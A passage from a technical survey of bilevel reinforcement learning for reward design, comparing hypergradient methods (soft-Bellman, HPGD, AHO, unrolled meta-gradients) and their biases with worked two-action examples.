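- ∇V*(s) = Σ π*(a|s) ∇Q*(s, a),
- ∇Q*(s, a) = ∇r_x(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) ∇V*(s′).

The last two lines are the ordinary Bellman equation for the value of a fixed policy, π*, with the reward gradient in place of the reward. So ∇Q*(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of reward gradients when the agent takes a in s and follows π* afterwards. It has one component per reward parameter, and any method that learns value functions can learn it. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, ∇Q* is a vector of expected discounted feature totals. Raising a feature's weight then makes an action more likely if that action leads to more of the feature than the agent's average choice in the same state.

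In the two-action example, ∇Q* is −1 for B and 0 for A, and ∇V* is −p. The first formula gives dp/dx = −p(1 − p)/τ, which matches the earlier result at τ = 1. A penalty on B also changes decisions that the agent makes before B is available. Suppose the agent first either enters the room where it will choose between A and B, or stays out for good. If γ = 0.9, τ = 1, x = 1 and the reward for staying out is set so that the agent enters half of the time, then ∇Q* for entering is 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.45, and the probability of entering falls by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.45 ≈ 0.11 per unit of penalty.

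The soft Bellman method solves a linear system with the matrix I − γP*, where P* contains the transition probabilities under the best policy. The implicit method also solves a linear system, but its matrix H has small eigenvalues wherever the policy barely reacts. Yang and colleagues prove that I − γP* always has an inverse, even if the agent's return is not concave, because the soft Bellman update brings any two value estimates closer by a factor of γ. Each further time step in the sum of reward gradients also shrinks the remaining error by a factor of γ, so with γ = 0.99 about 460 steps reduce it to one percent.

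The formula still assumes that the agent has finished training. In the two-action example with τ = 1, inserting an unfinished policy gives 0.2x − p(1 − p), the same estimate as the Fisher matrix gave. At x = 1, this estimate has the wrong sign if training stops at any p above about 0.72.

### Fitting preferences and steering the agent

When f is the average of a score over the agent's trajectories, the hypergradient has the same two terms as in PARL. The first is the direct derivative of the score, and the second accounts for how the probabilities of the trajectories change. The second term contains ∇ log π*, which equals (∇Q* − ∇V*)/τ by the closed form for π*.

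Yang and colleagues build three algorithms on this. The first, M-SoBiRL, requires known transition probabilities. In each outer step, it makes a fixed number of soft Bellman updates, starting from the previous Q-values, and one gradient step on the linear system. It solves the system in transposed form, so it needs one number per state instead of one for each pair of state and reward parameter. The second, SoBiRL, does not need the transition probabilities. It trains the policy to a set accuracy and then averages reward gradients along trajectories. The third, Stoc-SoBiRL, reduces the noise in those averages with momentum, which combines each new estimate with earlier ones.

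They tested SoBiRL on learning from preferences, with 3,000 pairs of trajectories per run and five runs per task. On the Atari game BeamRider, it averaged about 8,460 points, compared with 6,800 for PBRL and 6,120 for the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues. An agent trained on the true score reached 9,780. SoBiRL had the highest average of the preference-based methods on five of six tasks, but some margins were well within the variation between runs.

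The reward model that produced the better BeamRider agent predicted preferences correctly only about 54 percent of the time, compared with about 85 percent for the 2017 method's model. Yang and colleagues explain that the first term of the hypergradient fits the preferences and the second searches for rewards that lead to better policies. But the outer objective in this experiment is the prediction loss, which does not directly include the game score. Unless a better agent's trajectories are harder to tell apart, the 54 percent accuracy suggests that SoBiRL did poorly on the objective it was minimizing. The scores show that the method trains good agents, but they are weak evidence that it finds a lower F.

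### What the designer has to observe

A designer might not control how the agent learns. In *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment*, Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues (2024) let the agent use any learning algorithm that comes close enough to the best response. They also let the agent's problem depend on a random context, such as the season or the agent's own preferences. A single x then has to suit a population of agents, and F is an average over contexts.

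Their algorithm, HPGD, needs only trajectories from the trained agent, not its gradients or its training history. If the agent's action probabilities are off by about δ, the average squared hypergradient after T steps of size α is of order

1/(αT) + δ + α.

The last term is sampling noise, which smaller steps reduce. The agent's error δ is a bias, so more sampling does not remove it.

However, to estimate ∇Q* − ∇V* in a state, the designer must compare trajectories that start there but take different first actions. HPGD therefore assumes the designer can start the agent in any state with any first action. This is easy in the designer's own simulator but usually impossible with somebody else's robot.

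A designer who does control training can avoid much of the inner computation. Thoma and colleagues stop most training runs early, let a few continue, and weight the extra progress of the long runs more heavily to compensate. The average estimate is then the same as if every run had been long. Up to constants, the expected number of Q-learning updates falls from K·2^K to K², or from about 10,000 to 100 for K = 10, while the variance grows in proportion to K.

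They tested HPGD on a grid of four connected rooms. The agent heads for one of two goals, and the designer places reward penalties of up to 0.2 on cells to steer it through a marked cell. Placing no penalties is a local optimum. With τ = 0.001 and the lowest cost of penalties, HPGD scored 0.91, compared with 0.58 for a 2022 method that computes the exact hypergradient. The noise in HPGD's estimates apparently helped it escape the local optimum. But HPGD scored clearly higher in only two of nine settings, and with τ = 0.005 the exact method scored higher at all three cost levels.

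Kudo, Tanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, remove the need to restart the agent. Let Q_d(s, a) be the designer's return after the agent takes a in s. The agent's reaction in that state contributes the average of

Q_d(s, a) [∇Q*(s, a) − ∇V*(s)],

which is the covariance of Q_d and ∇Q* over the agent's actions. A covariance stays the same whichever of the two factors has its mean subtracted, so the average of

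[Q_d(s, a) − V_d(s)] ∇Q*(s, a)

is equal to it, where V_d(s) is the mean of Q_d over the agent's actions. The bracket, which Kudo and colleagues call the benefit, is how much better the action is for the designer than the agent's usual choice. The designer can learn Q_d and V_d as ordinary value functions and estimate ∇Q* from the rest of the trajectory that the agent actually followed.

For reward shaping with a single discount factor, rearranging the sum gives a simple rule. Write b_t for the benefit of the agent's action at time t. The derivative of the designer's return is

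(1/τ) E[Σ γᵗ (b₀ + … + b_t) ∇r_x(s_t, a_t)].

The designer should therefore raise the reward for events that tend to follow decisions with a positive benefit. Since the benefits are plain numbers, one backward pass through the reward function gives the derivatives for all its parameters.

Kudo and colleagues repeated the four-rooms test with one goal and batches of 100, fewer than the 104 states. Their method beat HPGD at all three temperatures τ. Without restarts, HPGD generally got worse as τ fell, because the agent rarely took two different actions in the same state. At τ = 0.001, HPGD placed no penalties, since its estimate captured their cost but not the agent's reaction. A version of HPGD that differed from the new method only in which factor had its mean subtracted also did worse, so the covariance step accounts for the improvement.

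They also criticize SoBiRL for keeping only the first step of the hypergradient. In the two-decision example, suppose the designer wants to reduce the chance that the agent enters and then picks B. The change in the first decision accounts for only 31 percent of the fall in that chance, so a first-step estimate misses the rest.

For their new method, Kudo and colleagues assume that the designer can read the agent's policy and value functions. If the designer can't, they suggest estimating these functions from samples. This assumption matters less in reward design, because the agent's value function enters their formula only if x changes the transitions. They also applied the method to a building whose insulation and airflow the designer sets, where it improved the designer's return faster than HPGD, which had to learn a separate value gradient for each of eight parameters.

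### Policies that cannot match the softmax

A neural network may be unable to represent exp(Q*/τ). A Gaussian policy, for example, has a single peak, while the softmax of Q* can have several. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* introduces AHO, a version of the method for this case. It compares the best policy the network can represent with the softmax of that policy's own Q-function, and defines two errors:

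- ε_kl bounds the average absolute difference between their log-probabilities;
- ε_fd bounds the average difference between the derivatives of those log-probabilities with respect to x.

The second error, ε_fd, can be large even when the first, ε_kl, is zero. In the two-action example with τ = 1, suppose a network picks B with probability 0.5 regardless of the penalty. At x = 1 it matches the softmax exactly, so ε_kl is zero. But the log-probabilities of the softmax change with the penalty at a rate of 0.5, while those of the network stay constant, so ε_fd is 0.5. The correct hypergradient for this network is +0.2, but the soft-Bellman formula gives −0.05.

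The error in AHO's hypergradient is at most proportional to ε_kl + ε_fd. More data does not reduce this error, but a larger network may. The algorithm never computes the Hessian, but the convergence proof assumes that the Hessian is invertible at the policy the algorithm finds and that the agent's return satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition.

On two simulated walking and running tasks with 500 preference queries each, AHO reached higher returns than the penalty method of Gaur and colleagues. The temperature in AHO's formula was 100, while the learned rewards lay between −1 and 1. In the two-action example, an agent at that temperature would pick B about half the time whatever the penalty. The temperature is listed among the settings specific to AHO, so it probably scaled down the reaction term and did not describe the agents that learned to walk. A run without the reaction term would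 show how much that term contributed.

### Rates of convergence

The theory measures progress by ε, the squared length of ∇F, usually averaged over the outer steps. The table omits constants and logarithms, and a dash means the analysis does not count samples.

| Method | Setting and main assumptions | Outer steps | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARL (Chakraborty and colleagues) | Unique best response, invertible Hessian; uses second derivatives | ε⁻¹ | – |
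| PBRL (Shen and colleagues) | Finite, fixed τ; λ at least of order ε^(−0.5) | λε⁻¹ | – |
| HPGD (Thoma and colleagues) | Finite, fixed τ; restarts from any state and action | ε⁻² | ε⁻⁴ if the agent uses Q-learning |
| M-SoBiRL (Yang and colleagues) | Finite, fixed τ; known transitions | ε⁻¹ | – |
| SoBiRL (Yang and colleagues) | Finite, fixed τ; exact averages | ε⁻¹ | – |
| Stoc-SoBiRL (Yang and colleagues) | Finite, fixed τ; restarts from any state and action | ε^(−1.5) | ε^(−3.5) |
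| Gaur and colleagues | Continuous; Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition on V − f/λ | ε⁻¹ | ε⁻³ |
| Zeng and colleagues, fixed τ | Finite; Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, invertible Hessian | ε⁻³ | ε⁻³ |
| Zeng and colleagues, τ falling to zero | Same, at every temperature | ε⁻¹⁰ | ε⁻¹⁰ |
| AHO (*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*) | Continuous; Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition on V, locally invertible Hessian | ε⁻¹ | ε⁻², plus an error that depends on ε_kl and ε_fd |

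The method of Kudo and colleagues estimates the same gradient as HPGD, so they carry over its guarantee. Halving ε takes four times as many samples with AHO and about eleven times as many with Stoc-SoBiRL. Outer steps are not comparable across rows, because one step may contain a whole training run or, for Zeng and colleagues, a single update of each quantity. Zeng and colleagues point out that their single loop can keep improving as it runs, whereas methods that train the agent to a preset accuracy in every outer step cannot improve on that target by running for longer. This limit applies to SoBiRL but not to M-SoBiRL, whose fixed number of inner updates does not depend on the target.

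A small ε means that F is nearly flat at the chosen x, but x may not be the best reward. In the two-action example with τ = 0.1, F has a local minimum at x ≈ 0.002, with a value of about 1.00, and its global minimum at x ≈ 1.36, with a value of 0.21. With no penalty, the squared slope of F is about 0.0000002. An algorithm that starts there satisfies almost any accuracy requirement without moving, even though the agent takes the forbidden action nearly every time.

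### The price of the temperature

The temperature determines where the designer's gradient is informative. The last column of the table shows the designer's cost when an agent without an entropy bonus trains on the chosen reward.

| τ | dp/dx at x = 0 | dp/dx at x = 1 | dp/dx at x = 1.5 | Best penalty | F at this τ | Cost with τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.0005 | −2.5 | −0.07 | 1.36 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
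| 1 | −0.20 | −0.25 | −0.24 | 1.23 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| 2 | −0.12 | −0.13 | −0.12 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 1.04 |

At τ = 0.1 the response is steep near the switch at x = 1 and almost flat elsewhere, so a step size small enough for the steep part makes hardly any progress on the flat parts.

The factor 1/τ also magnifies errors in the policy. Near the best penalty, an error of one percentage point in p changes the hypergradient by about 0.09 at τ = 0.1, but by only 0.001 at τ = 1. Sampling noise also increases as τ falls, because the agent rarely takes the informative actions. Estimating the reaction term to within 10 percent takes about 130 sampled choices at τ = 1 and 3,500 at τ = 0.1, even if the designer already knows each action's benefit. With no penalty and τ = 0.1, the agent picks A about once in 22,000 choices, so a designer who relies on samples will probably see only B.

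A high temperature smooths the gradient but changes the agent being modelled. At τ = 2 the best penalty is 0.62, and the designer expects the agent to choose B 55 percent of the time. An agent without an entropy bonus chooses B every time at that penalty, and the resulting cost of 1.04 is higher than the cost with no penalty. The same happens at any temperature above 1.25, because the best penalty is then below 1.

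Whether a temperature is high depends on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on the policy as dividing τ by ten. If x can scale the whole reward, the designer's optimizer can make the agent nearly deterministic even though τ is fixed, and the flat regions return. Over long episodes, the entropy bonus can also accumulate to as much as τ log(number of actions)/(1 − γ). In the four-rooms task, with four actions and γ = 0.99, this maximum is 0.14 at τ = 0.001 and 0.69 at τ = 0.005, while reaching the goal earns 1. Agents at different temperatures in that experiment therefore have noticeably different incentives, and a reward with a higher score is not necessarily better for an agent without the bonus.

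The temperature τ, like any regularization, should match the agent the designer will deploy. If that agent has no entropy bonus, the designer can lower τ during the search, as Zeng and colleagues do.

*Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) does without the closed form. Its agent must also satisfy a constraint, such as a limit on safety costs, and may have several best responses. The paper defines the designer's objective as the expected score of whatever policy a particular training algorithm returns. During training, it replaces each sampled reward with a random signal that takes one of two values and has the same mean. The parameters x then affect training only through the known probabilities of those signals, so the designer can compute an unbiased gradient without differentiating the policy or its updates. The drawback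 is that the signals add noise. In the two-action example, with rewards bounded by 2, a fixed reward of 1 becomes +4 with probability 0.625 and −4 otherwise. The resulting bound is about ε⁻⁸ samples when both levels must be accurate to ε.

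## Differentiating through the agent's learning steps: unrolled meta-gradients

The implicit and soft-Bellman formulas describe an agent that has finished training. Unrolling drops that requirement. It treats the training run itself as one long formula, which starts from a policy θ₀ and, K updates later, gives a policy θ_K(x). The designer differentiates this formula with respect to x. The result, usually called a meta-gradient, is the exact derivative of

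F_K(x) = f(x, θ_K(x)),

the designer's cost after K updates. If the agent really will stop after K updates, F_K is the right objective. It also depends on how fast the agent learns, so a meta-gradient can discover a helpful shaping reward when it starts with none, which an implicit hypergradient cannot do. If the agent will train for much longer than K updates, F_K is only a stand-in for F.

### Forward and backward through K updates

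Suppose each update is a policy-gradient step with step size α, so that θ_{k+1} = θ_k + α∇_θ V(x, θ_k). A change in x affects θ_{k+1} twice: it alters the reward in this update, and it has already altered θ_k. Write D_k for dθ_k/dx, and let H_k and J_k be the matrices H and J of the implicit method, evaluated at θ_k. The chain rule gives

D_{k+1} = (I − αH_k) D_k + αJ_k, with D₀ = 0.

Forward differentiation runs this recursion alongside training and multiplies the final D_K by ∂f/∂θ. Backward differentiation first completes the training run and stores every θ_k. It then sets u = ∂f/∂x and v = ∂f/∂θ at the final policy and works back from k = K − 1 to 0:

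1. Add αJ_kᵀv to u.
2. Replace v by (I − αH_k)v.

At the end, u is the meta-gradient. Both directions give the same result but need different amounts of computation and memory. Let n be the number of policy parameters and m the number of reward parameters.

| | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | n × m numbers, whatever K is | at least n numbers for each of the K updates |
| Extra work per update | m derivative products | one derivative product |
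| Cost of one product, in evaluations of the update | 2 to 2.5 | 3 to 4 |

The figures in the last row come from *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026). With a million weights and a hundred reward parameters, the forward method stores 10⁸ numbers however many updates there are, and the backward method reaches that after about a hundred updates. For large networks, most researchers use the backward method and keep K small. *PERK* (2025) trains a language model to absorb a long document through updates at test time. To save memory, it differentiates through only some of those updates, which makes the gradient slightly less accurate.

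### One update at a time

Setting K = 1 requires the least computation. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) used it in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* to extend Singh and Sorg's reward search from planning agents to learning agents. Their agent trains on the sum of the task reward and a learned "intrinsic" reward, which a second network produces. Each round updates the policy once on this sum, then updates the intrinsic reward once, with the task return of the new policy θ′ as the only objective.

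With the old θ held constant, D₁ contains no second derivatives. Let ψ_t again be the direction in parameter space that makes the action at time t more likely. The derivative of the task return is then

α Σ_t [∇J_task(θ′) · ψ_t] Σ_{i≥t} γ^{i−t} ∇r_x(s_i, a_i),

where J_task is the task return. The bracket is positive if repeating the action at time t would raise the task return. The designer should then raise the rewards that followed that action. It plays the same role as the benefit in the rule of Kudo and colleagues, but refers to one update of the policy instead of its full response.

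Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps per game, and on simulated robots. It outperformed the same learner without intrinsic rewards in most of these domains. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because they searched up to 24 combinations of its two extra settings and plotted the best results, while the baseline kept its standard settings.

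### Three approximations for a shaping weight

In the method of Hu and colleagues, x determines the weight z_x(s, a) on a given shaping reward:

r_x(s, a) = r_task(s, a) + z_x(s, a) r_shape(s, a).

Hu and colleagues show that the gradient of the true return is the average of Q(s, a) ∇_x log π(a|s), where Q is computed from the true reward. Using this formula requires knowing how the policy depends on x, and they give three algorithms that compute this dependence in different ways.

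*Explicit mapping* gives the policy network the weight z_x(s) as an additional input. The designer differentiates the network's output with respect to that input, holding θ constant. The computation required is proportional to m. But at any fixed x the weight is a function of the state, so the input adds no information and the network's output need not depend on it. The derivative may then be small even if retraining under a different weight would change the behavior greatly.

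*Meta-gradient learning*, the one-step method, holds the old θ constant and differentiates the latest update, in which x appears only through the rewards. Multiplying the factors in the right order avoids forming the n × m matrix, so the computation for a batch of N samples is proportional to N(n + m). With a deterministic policy, the update contains the derivative of Q with respect to the action, which cannot be computed from a sampled return. In this case, Hu and colleagues also feed z_x into the learned Q-function, which combines the first two methods.

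*Incremental meta-gradient learning* accounts for how the old θ depends on x instead of treating it as a constant. It keeps the matrix D from round to round and applies the forward recursion at each policy update. Since x also changes between rounds, D measures how θ would have changed if the designer had made the same small change to x in every past round. Hu and colleagues estimate that the second-derivative term takes on the order of Nn³ operations. Using Hessian-vector products with the m columns of D would reduce this to the order of Nnm, which is still about m times the computation for an ordinary policy gradient.

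They also suggest leaving out the second-derivative term, which is risky. In the two-action example at x = 1, with τ = 1 and α = 1, the full recursion, D ← 0.75D − 0.25, settles at the correct sensitivity of −1. Without the second-derivative term, it becomes D ← D − 0.25. The estimate then reaches −1 after four updates but keeps falling, to −10 after forty, because nothing shrinks the old contributions.

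### What the learned weights did

The first experiments used CartPole, with at most 200 steps per episode. The task reward is −1 when the pole falls and zero otherwise. Training lasted 1.2 million steps, with 20 random seeds per method. Every weight started at 1. The base learner was PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. One baseline added the shaping reward directly, and another converted it into a potential.

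With a helpful shaping reward (0.1 for pushing in the direction the pole leans), every shaping method did well. With discrete actions, PPO alone reached about 170 steps, while the shaping methods reached nearly 200. With continuous actions, the average weight rose from 1 to 1.5 under the one-step method and to 1.8 under the incremental one.

The harmful shaping reward subtracted 0.1 whenever the lean became smaller. Both baselines stayed low throughout. With continuous actions, explicit mapping reached 130 steps, while the two meta-gradient methods came close to the roughly 180 that PPO reaches without shaping. The learned weights were negative, so the algorithms had turned the penalty into a bonus. Hu and colleagues then froze these weights and used them to train new policies, which learned faster than in the first run and ended up better than PPO alone. This is their most convincing result,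 because it tests the reward on an agent that was not used to learn it.

A third version used shaping rewards drawn at random between −1 and 1. Explicit mapping did best with continuous actions, at about 170 steps. All three methods beat the baselines with discrete actions, reaching 150 steps.

In the first two tests, one weight is enough for all states, and the three algorithms' additional flexibility made them learn worse and more slowly than a baseline that learned only a single number. The three algorithms did better than the other methods when the shaping reward was helpful for a pole leaning right and harmful for a pole leaning left, because no single weight suits both cases.

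The second set of experiments used five simulated robots (Swimmer, Hopper, Humanoid, Walker2d and HalfCheetah) with ten seeds each and 3.2 million training steps, or 4.8 million for Walker2d. The shaping reward favored an average torque below 0.25, which tends to conflict with moving well. On Hopper, the two meta-gradient methods did far better than the baselines and slightly better than explicit mapping. Torque on Hopper first fell and then rose, apparently because the algorithms followed the shaping reward until its harm to the true return became visible. Hu and colleagues point out that the shaping reward makes these tasks harder, so the scores may be below the best in the field. The tests therefore show that the algorithms can overcome a bad shaping reward, which is a weaker result than showing that they can speed up a well-tuned agent. They also give little reason to use the incremental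 version, whose results were close to those of the one-step method.

None of the three algorithms restricts the shaping reward to a potential-based form, so a wrong weight can change the task the agent learns to solve. Bahrpeyma's survey shows the same pattern more generally. Of 21 methods that revise a shaping reward during training, none both selects it by measured return and provably preserves the optimal policy.

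### Unrolling in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still mostly unrolls a single update. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) simplifies the update of Zheng and colleagues so that it needs only trajectories from the policy, not the gradient of its log-probabilities, and the designer can use it with any kind of agent. *Constructive Conflict-Driven Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Diversity* (2025) learns intrinsic rewards for a team of agents by differentiating the team's true return through the updated policies. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) chooses the weights on several rewards while a language model trains on them. It states the choice as a bilevel problem but solves a greedy version, choosing the weights that give the lowest average loss after the next update.

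Other papers use the same derivative to tune something other than a reward. *AMFT* (2025) tunes the balance between imitating worked solutions and reinforcement learning when a language model learns to reason. It computes the meta-gradient by comparing the gradient on a validation batch with the difference between the imitation and reinforcement learning gradients, so it needs only one more gradient than ordinary training. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tunes a coefficient in the loss of an agent that learns from a fixed dataset. *MetaOPD* (2026) learns how much weight to give each token when a small language model learns from a larger one. It differentiates through a trial step of AdamW, the optimizer used in training, including its running averages and the clipping of large gradients. The plain step assumed in the formulas above would give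 a different derivative.

Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, keep several intrinsic rewards fixed and learn the policy from which training starts. In each round, copies of this base policy make five updates, each copy on its own intrinsic reward. The method then measures the copies' task return and carries its gradient back through the five unrolled updates to the base policy. When the task reward is very rare, the ordinary policy gradient is almost zero, but one of the copies may have found the reward.

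Cho and Tran illustrate the method with two quadratic objectives, a task optimum at (0, 0) and an intrinsic optimum at (0, −2). The base policy moves to a point from which five intrinsic updates reach the task optimum. With a step size of 0.1, that point is about (0, 4.1), so the base policy is poor and only the updated copy is good. Similarly, a learned reward can suit an agent that makes the planned number of updates but cause an agent that makes more to overshoot. They acknowledge that their gradient is a biased estimate of the true policy gradient. They report better returns and sample efficiency than their baselines on discrete and continuous tasks.

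### Short-horizon bias

Suppose the designer in the two-action example alternates one policy update with step size 1 and one small change to x, always continuing from the current policy. Because x moves slowly, the policy stays close to its best response. But the derivative covers only one update, so it counts a sensitivity of −p(1 − p) instead of −1, as if the designer had used a single Neumann term. The estimated slope of the designer's cost is

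0.2x − [p(1 − p)]²,

which again reaches zero at x ≈ 0.24 (F = 0.688) instead of 1.23 (F = 0.594). Smaller updates increase the error. With a step size of 0.1 the penalty settles at about 0.02, hardly better than no penalty at all.

A somewhat longer horizon may not help either. In the earlier example with eleven choices, the correct derivative is +0.225, but a meta-gradient through four, five or six updates gives −0.087, −0.088 and −0.085. A designer who lengthens the horizon until the estimate stops changing would therefore settle on a value with the wrong sign.

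Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, found a related failure when they used meta-gradients to tune step sizes. Their model is a quadratic loss with noisy gradients, steep in some directions and flat in others. A smaller step size lowers the loss immediately by damping the random fluctuations in the steep directions. It also slows progress in the flat directions, but this effect shows only much later. On a 1,000-dimensional problem, step sizes chosen to minimize the loss after the next update shrank far too quickly compared with a schedule optimized for the loss after 250 updates.

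The same happened with neural networks. At a horizon of 100 updates, the learned step sizes were several orders of magnitude too small, and even horizons of 1,000 updates could give much worse results than a hand-tuned constant step size. Wu and colleagues gave the outer optimizer enough time to solve its problem well, so the poor results came from the short horizon rather than a failed search.

In their model the bias disappears if there is no noise, or if all directions are equally steep. Reward design can still be biased under both conditions. The two-action example has no noise and only one direction, and its bias comes from the delay between a penalty's downside and its effect.

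Later work offers several remedies. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) replaces the return after one update with the return over the agent's whole lifetime. Each lifetime begins with a random policy and a task drawn from some distribution, and only the reward function carries over to the next. Singh and colleagues had optimized the same objective by exhaustive search, whereas this method uses its gradient. The lifetime objective credits exploration whose benefits come late, but the designer has to train many agents from scratch.

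Evolution strategies avoid backpropagation. They perturb the outer parameters in opposite directions, train under both versions, and compare the losses to estimate the gradient. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) uses a variant that works on short segments of a long run and keeps a record of earlier perturbations, so that the estimate remains unbiased for the full horizon. This removes the truncation error, but very long horizons can still make the outer training unstable. The method also needs many noisy trials when the reward has many parameters, which differentiating through training was meant to avoid.

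The incremental method of Hu and colleagues is a third remedy. In the two-action example, its D settles at −1 even with only one update per round, so the designer reaches x ≈ 1.23. The method works there because the policy stays near its best response and the second derivatives are exact.

A method with a convergence proof can still have this bias. *DRILL* (2026) trains a simulator of the environment so that training a policy inside the simulator improves the policy. Its error bound includes a term Bρ^K, with constants B and ρ < 1, for truncating backpropagation after K steps, and further terms for sampling noise and unfinished outer optimization. But the objective in the theorem is the return after a single policy update from a fixed starting policy. A larger K makes the gradient of this objective more accurate, but the objective still excludes later updates.

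### The curse of unrolling

Unrolling more updates can also make the derivative less accurate. *The Curse of Unrolling* (Scieur, Gidel and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for quadratic inner problems, the derivative's error can grow at first while the solution's error falls. Suppose each update multiplies the policy's error by 1 − αh, where α is the step size and h is the curvature, which depends on x. After k updates, the remaining error is proportional to (1 − αh)^k, and its derivative with respect to h is proportional to k(1 − αh)^(k−1). The extra factor of k can make the derivative grow at first. With α = 1 and h = 0.01, the error falls to 37 percent of its initial value after 100 updates, but k(1 − αh)^(k−1) rises from 1 after the first update to 37.

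The step size affects how long the derivative keeps getting worse. Scieur and colleagues find that the step size with the fastest guaranteed convergence of the solution can produce a bad initial phase that lasts about as many updates as the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. A step size below √2 divided by the largest curvature can avoid this phase under an additional assumption on the starting point, but the eventual convergence is slower. The Chebyshev method, which is faster than gradient descent on quadratic problems, has a similar peak but reaches it in roughly the square root of the number of updates gradient descent takes.

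The agent's return is not quadratic, and the two-action example shows a possible consequence. Here τ = 1, x = 1 and the step size is 4. Training starts from a policy with a score difference of θ = 5, which almost always chooses B.

| Updates K | Probability of B | Unrolled sensitivity dθ_K/dx | Meta-gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.980 | −0.34 | +0.193 |
| 9 | 0.939 | −1.07 | +0.139 |
| 12 | 0.606 | −2.70 | −0.445 |
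| 13 | 0.505 | −1.31 | −0.127 |
| 14 | 0.500 | −1.00 | −0.050 |

The policy improves with every update, but the sensitivity does not: it happens to be nearly right after nine updates, is off by 1.70 after twelve, and is right again after fourteen. At K = 12 the meta-gradient is nine times too large. It is still correct for an agent that stops after exactly twelve updates, because the policy is changing fast at that point and a slightly larger penalty makes it change sooner.

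Even with very small steps, the sensitivity still overshoots to about −2.6, because the return curves upward far from the best response, where the recursion amplifies D instead of shrinking it. The learning rule matters more than the step size. The mirror-descent update from the section on optimality penalties replaces θ by (θ + 1 − x)/2 when τ = η = 1. Its derivatives are the same at every policy, so the sensitivity after K updates is −(1 − 0.5^K) from any starting point and never overshoots.

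Mehmood and colleagues extend the analysis beyond quadratic problems. They assume that each update brings any two policies closer by at least a factor ρ < 1. The derivative's error after k updates is then at most

ρ^k · (initial error of the derivative) + kρ^(k−1) Γ · (initial error of the policy),

where Γ measures how much the derivatives of the update vary from one policy to another. The second term is the source of the curse. Mirror descent in the two-action example has Γ = 0.

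Their remedy is to run the first T updates without differentiating them. This multiplies the second term by ρ^T, since the policy is already better when differentiation starts. It also saves computation that the designer can spend on training. If one derivative product takes as much computation as three updates, then running 800 updates and differentiating only the last 400 takes as much as running 500 and differentiating them all.

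In the example with twelve updates, differentiating only the last one gives a sensitivity of −0.67 instead of −2.70. Differentiating the last two gives −0.99, and the last three −1.23. It is hard to know in advance how many updates to differentiate. Differentiating fewer makes the first term of the bound larger, and Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that ρ and Γ are usually unknown and that the assumption about ρ may fail. In this example, it fails when p is above about 0.82.

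Starting each training run from the previous policy has a similar effect, because the run then skips the early phase of training. Mehmood and colleagues recommend this as the practical solution, but it is not enough for reward design. The scheme that settled at x ≈ 0.24 did this too, and it settled there even though its policy was almost exactly optimal throughout. The differentiated part of the run should begin after the early phase and still be long enough for the agent to react to a change in reward.

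### When x changes the data

The recursion for D assumes exact gradients, but a policy-gradient agent estimates them from its own trajectories. A different x would have produced a different policy and therefore different trajectories. This problem does not arise in ordinary hyperparameter tuning, where the data are fixed.

The first update is safe. The starting policy does not depend on x, so neither does its data, and it is enough to differentiate the rewards. From the second update on, differentiating a stored batch gives only part of the answer. For a single decision with reward R, the second derivative of the expected reward is

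E[R ∇² log π] + E[R ∇log π (∇log π)ᵀ].

Holding the batch fixed leaves only the first term. The second term accounts for the change in which actions the agent samples. Hu and colleagues' incremental formula contains only a term of the first kind.

In the two-action example at x = 1, both actions have a reward of 1, so the expected reward does not depend on the policy, and the two terms of its second derivative, −0.25 and +0.25, cancel. If the designer drops the second term and treats the entropy bonus exactly, the recursion converges to a sensitivity of −0.5 instead of −1. The hypergradient becomes +0.075 instead of −0.05, so the designer lowers the penalty instead of raising it. Adding 10 to both rewards would not change the agent's behavior, but it would shrink the estimated sensitivity to −0.08. Subtracting the average reward before computing the gradient, a common way to reduce noise,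 removes the error here because the two actions have the same reward. In general, it removes only part of the error.

A second bias comes from using one batch twice. The one-step derivative multiplies two estimates, the effect of x on the policy and the effect of the policy on the task return. The product is unbiased only if the two estimates are independent. Zheng and colleagues note that the second estimate requires a new episode from the updated policy. To save data, they reuse the old episode and reweight it by importance sampling. This corrects for the difference between the two policies, but the same random actions still enter both estimates. In the two-action example with small updates, using a single sampled choice twice overstates the agent's reaction by a factor of 1/p on average. With N choices, the factor is 1 + (1/p − 1)/N. The bias is therefore harmless for large batches unless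 the action is rare. At p = 0.01 and N = 100, the reaction still appears about twice as large as it is.

Other methods collect fresh data for the outer step. Hu and colleagues run the updated policy before they change the weights, and *Constructive Conflict-Driven Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Diversity* does the same. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes a 2021 method by Veeriah and colleagues that also does this and learns separate rewards for an agent's sub-skills.

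Fresh data remove this bias but not the noise. Estimating the one-step reaction to within 10 percent takes about 200 choices in each of the two batches when p = 0.5, and about 3,800 when p = 0.05. Each additional differentiated update multiplies the estimate by another noisy matrix.

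## When the agent has several best responses or its response jumps

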